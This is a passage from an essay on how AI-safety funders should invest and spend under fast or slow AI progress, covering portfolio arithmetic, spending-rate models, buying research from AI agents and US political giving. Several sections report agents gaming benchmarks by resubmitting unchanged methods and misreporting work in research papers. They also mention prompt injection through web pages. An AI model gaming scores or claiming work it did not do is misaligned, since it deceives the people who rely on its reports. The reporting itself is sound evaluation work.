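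### Jaan Tallinn's policy

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has practised something like mission-correlated investing for years. He led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and invested again in 2022. He put in about $60M altogether, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. The article cites a Forbes estimate that he still owns 1.15% of the company. At the listing price, that stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid.

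Before Anthropic went public, Tallinn defended this approach in an online discussion. He said people often asked him why he invests in AI if it worries him. He described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He said any better policy would have to account for three facts: prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other backers; he gives more when he is richer; and his giving is more needed in worlds where AI progresses faster.

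The last two together make up the covariance argument, which works only if each dollar does more good in a fast world. Tallinn didn't say why he thought a dollar would do more good in that case.

Tallinn accepted that one criticism was fair. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn read this as choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position, instead of asking what one investor's money would change. Dai replied that his reasons were simpler. He had mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, getting involved in something he thought increased the risk, and becoming biased in the company's favour.

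Another participant argued that Anthropic would have been harder to start without Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the other early investor from the same circle. Tallinn disagreed, but conceded that having safety-minded investors might have helped the company recruit its first staff.

Someone then asked Tallinn whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, and how likely he was to do so before the transition. He agreed that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving, and said his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds would not work too well if the transition was very close. He also cited illiquidity, along with cryptocurrency prices, when asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not made some grants its evaluators wanted.

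The listing has only partly solved this problem. According to CzechCrunch, Tallinn can't sell yet. His stake is well above the 0.5% threshold, so part of it may stay locked until November 2027, six years after his first investment. If the transition comes at the end of 2027, the locked part will be almost useless for safety work. If it comes in 2032, he will have plenty of time to sell, and the harder task will be finding good uses for a stake worth about 250 times what the fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

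### How much has to arrive in time

The two-world example shows how much delay would cancel an AI-heavy portfolio's advantage. The AI-heavy portfolio has $300M in the fast world and $100M in the slow one, while the diversified portfolio has $200M in each. If a dollar does three times as much good in the fast world and all the money arrives in time, the AI-heavy portfolio averages 500 units of good and the diversified one averages 400.

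Now let *u* be the usable share in the fast world, and suppose that all the money is usable in the slow one. If only the AI-heavy portfolio suffers a delay, it does more good when:

(3 × 300*u* + 100) / 2 > 400

450*u* > 350

*u* > 78%

This could describe a founder whose lab shares are locked, compared with a foundation that can sell its diversified holdings whenever it likes. If the delay makes the same share of both portfolios unusable, the AI-heavy portfolio wins when:

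(3 × 300*u* + 100) / 2 > (3 × 200*u* + 200) / 2

150*u* > 50

*u* > 33%

Most funders will be somewhere between these cases. If a share *d* of the diversified portfolio is usable, more than ⅔*d* + 1/9 of the AI-heavy one must be usable. For example, if 90% of the diversified portfolio is usable, the AI-heavy one needs a usable share of more than about 71%.

A smaller multiplier leaves less room for delay. If a dollar does only 1.2 times as much good in the fast world, the break-even points rise to 94% and 83%. When only the AI shares are slow to sell, the AI-heavy portfolio needs a usable share above two-thirds however large the multiplier is, because it has to deliver more than $200M in the fast world to do more good than the diversified one.

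The foundation could also give its $100M away now. If a dollar given today does as much good as one given later, this produces (3 × 100 + 100) / 2, or 200 units. Both portfolios also produce 200 when the usable share is one-third. Below that, the diversified portfolio beats the AI-heavy one, but giving immediately beats both. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but in general, a funder that expects most of its money to arrive too late should consider when to spend before it considers which stocks to hold.

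A funder should avoid counting the same delay twice. The usable share accounts for money that misses the deadline, so if the multiplier of three also accounts for it, the break-even points above are too strict.

### Whether share prices move first

How much of the money is usable also depends on when the shares rise. Suppose the fast world reaches full automation in three years, and the AI-heavy portfolio grows from $100M to $300M over that time. If the money takes a year to produce useful results after a sale, the foundation has to sell by the end of the second year, and if it takes two years, the foundation has to sell by the end of the first.

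The table compares three paths for the AI shares with a diversified portfolio that grows steadily from $100M to $200M. As before, a dollar does three times as much good in the fast world, and all the money is usable in the slow one.

| Path in the fast world | Money in time, one-year wait | Average good | Money in time, two-year wait | Average good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares rise in the first year | $300M | 500 | $300M | 500 |
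| AI shares rise steadily | $208M | 362 | $144M | 266 |
| AI shares rise only in the last year | $100M | 200 | $100M | 200 |
| Diversified, rising steadily | $159M | 338 | $126M | 289 |

With a steady rise, AI shares end up worth slightly more than the diversified portfolio if the wait is one year, and less if it is two. The same delay costs AI shares more because they grow faster, so more of their gain comes at the end. Lock-ups make this worse because they can lengthen the wait for AI shares. If the AI shares need two years and the diversified portfolio needs one, the figures are 266 for the AI shares and 338 for the portfolio.

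There is good reason to expect an early rise, because a share's price depends on the profits investors expect. Evidence that AI will earn enormous profits in 2030 should raise prices as soon as investors believe it. If they become convinced a year or two before the transition, early holders could sell in time to fund useful work.

But investors may not be convinced until very late. Those who are convinced may not know which companies will collect the profits, or whether governments will take most of the money. Some possible outcomes can't affect prices much. An investor who thinks AI will kill everyone in 2030 has no way to profit from being right, so has little reason to trade on that belief.

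Anthropic's valuation is ambiguous evidence on whether markets have priced in transformative AI. At $1.5 trillion, it was about 46 times the company's annualised revenue for the first half of 2026, so investors clearly expected a lot of growth. But revenue in that half-year was nearly 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A company growing that fast could have a high valuation even if none of its investors had thought about automated AI research.

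We can't infer from the price how likely investors think a fast world is, because we don't know what they think Anthropic would be worth in one. Suppose the price is $1.5 trillion and Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion in a slow world. If it would be worth $3 trillion in a fast world, the price implies a 25% chance of that world, but if it would be worth $10 trillion, the chance is only about 6%. Both calculations ignore interest and risk.

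Changes in the price are a little more informative. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, but cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Ordinary financial news moved their estimates by hundreds of billions of dollars. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In the week of the listing, Neil Wilson, a Saxo Bank strategist quoted by Gulf News, was still asking whether the AI bubble was starting to end.

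Interest rates would be a broader test, because they don't depend on which company wins. People who expect to be dead or far richer in ten years have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher inflation-adjusted rates. But heavy borrowing to build data centres would also raise rates, so a rise wouldn't prove that investors expect a transition soon.

Investors have responded to AI progress, as the value of Tallinn's stake shows, but they seem unlikely to have fully priced in a transition in 2027 or 2028. AI shares could therefore rise a lot if progress is fast, but the gains may come too late to use. A funder who buys AI shares because investors are slow to price in AI progress should also expect to wait for the gains.

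### How fast to spend

Some researchers have modelled how fast to spend a fund when the date of AGI is unknown. In an early model, Dickens asked how quickly all AI safety donors together should spend a fixed sum. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They know neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research is needed. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies; otherwise, they can enjoy whatever money is left.

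With a median date of around 2050, spending under the best plan peaked at about 3% of the money a year. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median a decade away, it was to spend just 5% a year in the first decade.

These rates are low partly because the donors value leftover money. In an earlier draft where they didn't, the best plan was to spend far more per decade, and sometimes everything at once. Dickens also assumed that donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research, which makes waiting look safer than it is. If research takes two years to organise and finish, any money the donors still hold two years before AGI is too late to fund research that finishes before AGI.

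He noted that the model could also describe people's time, which a field can spend on either recruitment or research. If the field had 1% of the people it needed, recruitment grew its workforce by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until then. That plan would be a disaster if AGI came early, so the results of these models depend heavily on the dates assumed.

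Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. In it, a single funder controls all the community's money for AI risk, which they estimate at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research, and doubling the spending on influence produces 15% more influence. Influence loses half its value in about three years. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve.

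The table shows the average share of the fund that the best plan spent each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% a year and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was spending 3% at most. Difficulty raises the best spending rate in the top row and lowers it in the others because the curve is S-shaped. If safety is hard and time is short, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve. With more time, it can save and get there later.

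Spending faster helped most when AGI was close. With a median AGI date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms, compared with spending a constant 4% a year. With a median date of 2050 and a hard problem, the improvement was less than 2%.

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should spend, thought the approach was broadly right for someone who could direct the whole field's budget. A doner who controls only part of it also has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic and much harder to solve. He also found mistakes that he thought were large enough to make the numerical results unreliable.

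One mistake was in the "fire alarm", an optional feature that warns the funder shortly before AGI. Research in the model grows with spending raised to some power, and changing that power after the warning makes the results depend on the unit of money. For example, if the power falls from 0.3 to 0.2, $100M spent after the warning buys 63% as much research as the same amount spent before it when spending is measured in millions of dollars, but only 16% as much when it is measured in single dollars.

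Cook replied that this error didn't affect the main results because they assumed no spending after a warning. It does cast doubt on the results that allowed such spending, in which being able to spend 10% of the fund in the last six months made the outcome 36% better. A late burst of spending may well be valuable, but the 36% figure is poor evidence of how valuable it is.

The timelines in both models are now out of date. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer's shortest median timeline was about eight years, but some forecasters now expect AI research to be automated within two. A funder who spends 35% of the remaining money each year would have 42% of it left after two years, even without investment returns. If grants take a year to produce results, only the 35% spent in the first year would produce them in time. A funder who spends 5% a year would waste almost the whole fund.

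A funder who is confident of a transition in two years should therefore spend much faster than either model recommends, up to the point where the field can't use more. Few funders should be that confident, and one who spends everything now will have nothing left if progress turns out to be slow. But as a funder gives more weight to the fastest forecasts, its rate of giving matters more and its choice of shares matters less, because money spent this year is no longer invested.

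### Ways to shorten the wait

A funder can sell in stages instead of waiting for the best price. Take the AI shares that rise steadily from $100M to $300M over three years, with a year between sale and results. Selling everything at the end of the second year brings in $208M, but all of it comes too late if the transition arrives six months early. Selling half after one year and half after two brings in $176M, which is 15% less. All of that is useful if the transition arrives when expected, and $72M of it is still useful if the transition is six months early.

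Borrowing against the shares is another way to get cash early. Suppose the foundation borrows $50M against its $100M of AI shares and grants it immediately. If only half of the later payoff is usable in the fast world, borrowing raises the average good done from 275 units to about 313, ignoring interest, because the $50M is granted while all of it can be used. That is still less than the diversified portfolio's 400 units, if that portfolio has no delay.

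The danger is a temporary fall in the share price. If the lender requires the loan to stay below 60% of the shares' value, a 17% fall would force the foundation to repay some of the loan or sell shares. Anthropic's shares fell 21% between their first trade on 19 November and the close on 23 November. Lock-up agreements also commonly forbid holders from pledging their shares as security, so the people who most need to borrow may be unable to.

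A foundation can shorten the delay by committing to grants in advance. While its shares are still locked, it can assess proposals and sign agreements, and grantees can recruit. A six-month lock-up then adds little to the total delay, because this work happens during it.

But grantees can hire before the money arrives only if they trust the promise of it. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, but Canelakes found that the prospectus describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders also have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients, so no charity could safely sign an employment contract on the basis of these pledges.

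A promise of shares has a different weakness, because its value changes every day. Canelakes calculated that Anthropic's other charitable commitments, which are all in shares, lost about $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November. A foundation could guarantee each grantee a minimum in dollars, hold that amount in safe assets, and promise more if the shares rise. The grantee could then start hiring with the guaranteed money straight away and plan how to expand if the rest arrived.

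## Buying research done by AI systems

Most limits on fast spending come from a shortage of people. If AI systems could do safety research, a funder could pay for computation instead of hiring researchers, and the work could start the same day. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, anyone can run as many equally skilled copies as they can pay for, without recruiting.

Stein-Perlman, the grant evaluator, saw this as one of the few ways to spend much more. In early 2026 he estimated that almost $100B was available for AI safety, mostly from Anthropic shares, though he knew of another reasonable estimate of $40B. He thought AI safety organisations could use only about a thirtieth of the total. Donors might be able to spend almost unlimited sums on inference (running trained AI models) during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. But he called this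 very uncertain. Even if AI labour proved important, he wasn't sure that donors could spend $10B on it well.

In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson go further and make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI labour would remove the need to hire. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if donors can learn to give well only through sequential real-world experience, which AI labour couldn't speed up.

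### How AI labour changes the capacity argument

In the earlier example with $16B to spend, the last dollar did 0.03 units of good if donors had two years and 0.13 units if they had eight. Suppose they can also buy research done by AI systems, which does 0.1 units of good per dollar however much they buy. They would fund human projects until another dollar did less than 0.1 units of good, then spend any remaining money on AI systems' research. The last dollar would then do four-fifths as much good with two years as with eight, instead of a quarter as much.

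If AI research did 0.13 units or more per dollar, the last dollar would do equal good in both worlds. AI labour can therefore remove the penalty for spending in a hurry, but it makes a dollar do more good in the fast world than in the slow one only if the AI research sold in the fast world is better or cheaper. Without the penalty, the decision depends on the curve linking research to risk. In the comparison between an early, abrupt transition and a late, gradual one, *k* was 0.5 on the S-shaped curve when 25 cents of each dollar became useful research in the early transition. If 80 cents did, *k* would be 1.5, and the funder should hold more AI shares instead of fewer.

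AI labour could also shorten the wait between selling shares and getting results. With a steady rise in AI shares and a two-year wait, the AI-heavy portfolio does less good than the diversified one, 266 units against 289. If the money instead buys AI research that finishes within three months, the AI-heavy portfolio does more good, 461 units against 383. It still does slightly more, 392 units against 383, if the whole rise in AI shares comes in the last year.

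This helps only if AI systems can do useful safety research while there is still time to apply it. The evidence from 2026 suggests they can do some of it, mainly where a computer can score the results.

### Work that a computer can score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time. Computing and model access cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

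*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each method on a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download). A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

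The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. They also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts it checked. In most of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

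Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. On all seven failures these researchers worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The agents had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

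An outside group could buy this kind of research now. Anthropic sells access to the model behind the agents, the small models are free to download, and Chen and colleagues published their code. It would be harder for outsiders to find out whether the methods work on the systems that companies deploy. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, a test that only someone inside the company could have run. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance, though they suspected that they had applied the method badly.

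### Work that needs judgement

Much AI safety research is open-ended, with no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model access and further credit for computing. The original authors then graded the results.

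They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the study's collaborators. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

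Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged the agents to use it. If agents stop after spending about $1,200, a funder can't spend more by giving each project a bigger budget.

A larger test, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. Scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, supplied 15 ideas for follow-up studies that nobody had yet published and the conditions each paper had to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote all 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all of its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

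The standard was strict, since missing a single condition meant failing. The integrity failures are more worrying, because a funder can't use a false result, whereas an unimpressive one may still be useful. Newer models did better on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. Astra also did the grading, so it may have favoured its own work.

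*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns against reading too much into failures by older models. On one test of scientific work, it lists Opus 4.8 at 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 53% and Astra at 65%, though the models' developers reported the last two scores. These gains are a good reason to expect better results than Kirgis and colleagues found. But Lee and colleagues included Astra, and it produced no paper that met the scientists' conditions. For now, an outside funder who pays for open-ended research by AI systems should expect a lot of competent engineering and few finished answers.

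### What $100M buys

At $22 an hour, $100M buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, enough to run 520 agents continuously for a year. The same amount would buy 667,000 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. They put the cost of an agent at only $4 an hour, so $100M would buy 25 million hours, but that excludes the chips on which the agents run experiments. The agents in the NeurIPS test used roughly $7–9 of model access an hour, also excluding chips for experiments.

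Someone then has to check the output. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to spend days on each review. Suppose a careful review takes 16 hours and a reviewer can spend 1,000 hours a year on reviews, about half a full-time job. The table shows what happens if a funder spends $100M in a year at $22 per agent-hour. Its three lengths come from the studies above.

| Agent-hours per result | Results from $100M | Reviewers needed | Yearly spending that 200 reviewers can keep up with |
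|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4, the average for Lee and colleagues | 316,000 | 5,050 | $4M |
| 144, as for Kirgis and colleagues | 31,600 | 505 | $40M |
| 800, as for Wen and colleagues | 5,680 | 91 | $220M |

Two hundred reviewers would be a seventh of the AI safety field, by Abramovitch's count. Spending $10B in a year would require about 9,100 reviewers, even if the money went to 800-hour projects. Stein-Perlman's doubt about spending $10B well therefore looks reasonable unless people can stop checking most of the work.

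The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified reviewers, not money. A funder could afford a six-day project, which costs about $3,200 for computation and $2,400 for review at $150 an hour. But training more reviewers takes time, and there may not be enough of it if AI progress is fast. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if the number of reviewers stays fixed while output grows tenfold, each result gets a tenth of the attention. A 16-hour review would shrink to about an hour and a half, which is rarely long enough to repeat an experiment.

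A funder could spend more without adding reviewers by paying for bigger experiments. If extra chips raised the cost to $220 per agent-hour, 200 reviewers could keep up with ten times as much spending. This would do more good only if researchers learned more from bigger experiments, as they might when testing whether a method works on large models.

### Ways to reduce the checking

When a computer can score the work, people need to check only the winning methods. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $5,300 at $22 per agent-hour, so $100M would pay for about 19,000 searches like those in the August study. That study covered ten failures, so a funder would run out of good benchmarks long before it spent $100M.

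AI systems could help build more benchmarks, but so far they need detailed instructions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had an agent at Meta create tests for other research agents. Without human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%, so the test is nearly useless for measuring progress. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, Opus 5 scored 66% on one test and 84% on another. A one-sentence instruction helped less. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results when the benchmarks were already fixed. People's time is probably better spent deciding what to measure than suggesting how to raise the score.

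AI reviewers could also discard weak results before people see them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of results are good, and an AI reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the rest. People would then see 14% of the output, and about a third of that would be good. Two hundred human reviewers could keep up with $280M a year of six-day projects instead of $40M.

It is unclear whether AI reviewers are that accurate. In the NeurIPS test, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the same flaws as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good one. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Human teams scored 94%, AI-assisted teams 91%, and AI-led teams about 37%. Newer models may do better, but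 the gap is large.

A reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the paper. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, pay to verify it or trust it unchecked. If the readers all rely on the same AI model, they make the same mistakes. An AI reviewer that prefers papers agreeing with its own answer makes this worse, because it rejects the evidence that would have corrected its mistakes.

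*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this concern to AI safety. Even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, agents might produce a convincing argument that a new system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then trust a system it shouldn't. Such research does harm, but every curve linking research to risk so far is based on the assumption that more research always helps at least a little.

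### Access to the strongest models

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that no outsider could have bought, using Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Developers would need to do something similar in a fast transition, when each model might have to help align the next. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the similar scores don't mean the two models were equally safe overall.

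A company has the most reason to keep a model to itself when the model can speed up the company's own research. Selling access would help competitors and use computing power that the company wants. Outsiders might then have to work with older models just when safety research matters most. On the scientific test above, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as high as Astra. If useful research fell in the same proportion, a dollar spent on the older model would do about a third as much good.

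This weakens the argument that AI labour removes the penalty for haste. When AI progress is slow, a company has less to lose by selling its best model, and donors have longer to use it.

### What companies would do anyway

Donors may pay for research that AI companies would have done anyway. Anthropic's researchers led both studies that produced useful safety methods, and AI companies have their own models, chips and reviewers. They also have commercial reasons to fix many of the ten failures, since customers don't want an assistant that invents facts or follows instructions hidden in a web page. If a company would have done 80% of the work a donor buys, each agent-hour that wouldn't otherwise have happened costs the donor $110 instead of $22. At 85%, it costs about as much as an hour of a human researcher's time.

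The discount should be smaller for work that companies would rather not do or that others wouldn't trust them to do, such as independent checks of their safety claims. MacAskill and Davidson suggest using AI systems to research information security, how AI models work internally, and defences against engineered pandemics. Companies do invest in the first two, so a donor should ask what work they are leaving out.

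If AI companies spend heavily on automated safety research during the transition, a donor's dollar would be worth less under logarithmic returns, but it could be worth more under the S-shaped curve, especially if AI progress is fast.

### Ways to prepare

Computation may also become more expensive. If an agent can replace a researcher who costs $150 an hour, companies will bid for its time until the price gets much closer to $150, unless supply grows quickly enough. MacAskill and Davidson expect cognitive work to become abundant during an intelligence explosion, which would push the price down. There could be a shortage at first and abundance later, but a shortage in the months that matter most would mean donors' money buys less research when they need it.

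One response is to hold AI shares, on the theory that they rise with the price of computation. Another is to pay now for computation to use later. The table compares the two options for $100M, using the portfolio payoffs from the two-world example and assuming that an agent-hour still costs $22 in the slow world.

| Preparation | Agent-hours in a fast world at $66 | Agent-hours in a fast world at $150 | Agent-hours in a slow world at $22 |
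|---|---|---|---|
| AI-heavy portfolio | 4.5 million | 2.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Diversified portfolio | 3.0 million | 1.3 million | 9.1 million |
| Prepaid at $22 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |

At $66, the AI-heavy portfolio buys more in the fast world than the diversified one. But a higher price also lowers *k*, because each dollar does less good in the fast world, so expecting expensive computation is not by itself a reason to own AI shares. If an agent-hour does three times as much good in the fast world and costs three times as much, a dollar does equal good in both worlds and the three options tie. At $150, prepaying does the most good on average and the AI-heavy portfolio does the least. A funder who expects computation to become very expensive should therefore try to fix the price in advance.

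A prepaid contract with an AI company should cover the strongest model the company uses, including unreleased ones, and specify who gets priority when computing is short. Credit for today's models would be a poor substitute, since those models may be obsolete by the time the funder uses it. The company might still refuse to deliver for safety reasons or because a government told it to. A funder could limit the risk by paying a smaller fee now for the right to buy at a fixed price later, and by signing with more than one company.

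Owning chips protects a funder if a company withdraws access to its models, but the funder can then run only models it can obtain. All three open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested failed the integrity check on every paper, as did three of the closed ones. Chips also need power and staff, and they lose value as better ones appear. They make the most sense for experiments on open-weight models, and a group can rent out any chip time it doesn't use.

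AI shares are easier to sell than chips or a private contract, and the funder can spend the proceeds on people if AI labour is less useful than expected. But owning shares doesn't guarantee access to AI labour or computing. Shares in chip makers and data-centre owners should follow the price of computing more closely than shares in AI companies do, because AI companies have to buy computing.

Buying a lot of computation today makes sense mainly for work that agents already do well. Some donors give computing directly. Nvidia, for example, has promised UK researchers computing that it values at $50M a year. That much money would buy 2.3 million agent-hours at $22 each, although a grant of chips doesn't include access to closed models.

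A safety funder could start much smaller, spending $1M on about 180 six-day projects and also on three half-time reviewers to check them all. If the reviewers recorded which results they would have paid a human researcher for, the funder could make its own estimate of how much good a dollar of AI labour does. It could repeat this with each new generation of models and sign larger contracts once the results justified them.

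## Spending on politics and public advocacy

Political campaigns can use extra money faster than researchers can. A campaign that already has an advertisement can spend another million dollars on airtime within days, without hiring anyone. Groups on both sides of the AI debate spent more than $27M on a 2026 primary for a single US House seat.

Political spending might therefore be a good use for money that arrives suddenly when AI progress is fast. But the spending also has to change a law or a government decision before the transition, and faster AI progress doesn't by itself make legislatures act faster.

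### Attention, calendars and opponents

When fast progress leads to AI systems taking over people's work or causing accidents, voters notice, and politicians who had avoided the subject have to take a position. Governments also make decisions sooner, and an early law often becomes the starting point for later ones. A donor who pays for lobbying then may influence rules that would otherwise have been years away.

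Elections, however, happen on fixed dates. The table counts the regular federal elections left after November 2026.

| Transition | Elections before it | Time in office for someone first elected in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | None | None |
| End of 2029 | 2028 | About a year |
| End of 2035 | 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 | Up to seven years, if re-elected |

Apart from special elections, money that is still invested today can't help put anyone new in Congress before January 2029. If the transition comes sooner, that money can only pay for lobbying and public campaigns aimed at people already in office. Political careers take even longer to build. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, spent ten years in the state senate before winning a seat in Congress this November.

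Opponents may also have more to spend when AI progress is fast, because AI companies and their investors get richer. Suppose safety advocates' chance of winning a dispute equals their share of total spending on it. If each side spends $100M, another $1M for the advocates raises their chance by 0.25 percentage points. If fast progress triples only the industry's spending, the extra $1M adds 0.19 points. If it triples both sides' spending, which is plausible when both depend on AI fortunes, the extra $1M adds 0.08 points. For a political dollar to do as much good as it would under slower progress, winning would have to be worth 1.3 times as much in the first case and three times as much in the second.

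### What American law lets donors do

Most AI safety money sits in foundations and other charities, which can't pay for most political work.

| Route | Limit on a gift | Can it support candidates? | Tax-deductible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a candidate for Congress | $7,000, covering the primary and the general election | Yes | No |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, but it can't coordinate its advertising with them | No |
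| 501(c)(4) group | None | Yes, if this isn't its main activity | No |
| 501(c)(3) charity | None | No, though most can do some lobbying | Yes |

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts in federal races. These committees exist because of a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Citizens United* (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, can lobby without limit and usually doesn't have to disclose its donors.

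Private foundations face tighter rules than other charities. They can pay for policy research and public education, but tax penalties effectively stop them from funding lobbying directly, and they can't support candidates at all. Donor-advised funds can't support candidates either. An Anthropic employee who moves shares into one gets a tax deduction but can never spend that money on elections.

Individual donors who haven't yet taken the deduction can therefore give to political campaigns, which the largest AI safety funders can't do, but they lose the tax relief. For someone who pays 40% tax on extra income, $100 of earnings can become a $100 gift to charity or a $60 gift to a campaign, so each dollar given to the campaign has to do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity to match it.

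The law limits how much each person can give directly to a candidate, so raising a large sum this way takes many donors. Employees of AI companies gave more than $450,000 directly to Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who made AI safety central to his run for Congress, which is about what 65 people could give at the legal maximum. Candidates also pay less than outside groups for the same television slots, so a dollar given directly buys more airtime.

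Groups that can accept unlimited donations raise money more easily, but the money is harder to trace. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats who favour AI regulation, received about $3.3M in the second quarter from an allied super PAC, funded largely by Anthropic's executives and staff. It received nearly $10M more from an allied 501(c)(4), whose donors the public can't see. Undisclosed funding is common far beyond AI. The Brennan Center counted at least $1.9 billion of spending from undisclosed sources in the 2024 federal elections.

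### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants one national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its main backers are venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First, founded in response, wants stronger rules and opposes overriding state laws. Its money comes mainly from Anthropic and its employees.

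Each side has a serious argument. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small firms and might drive some services out of a state. On the same panel, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both groups also have interests to protect. According to the campaign-finance tracker Citation Needed, critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business.

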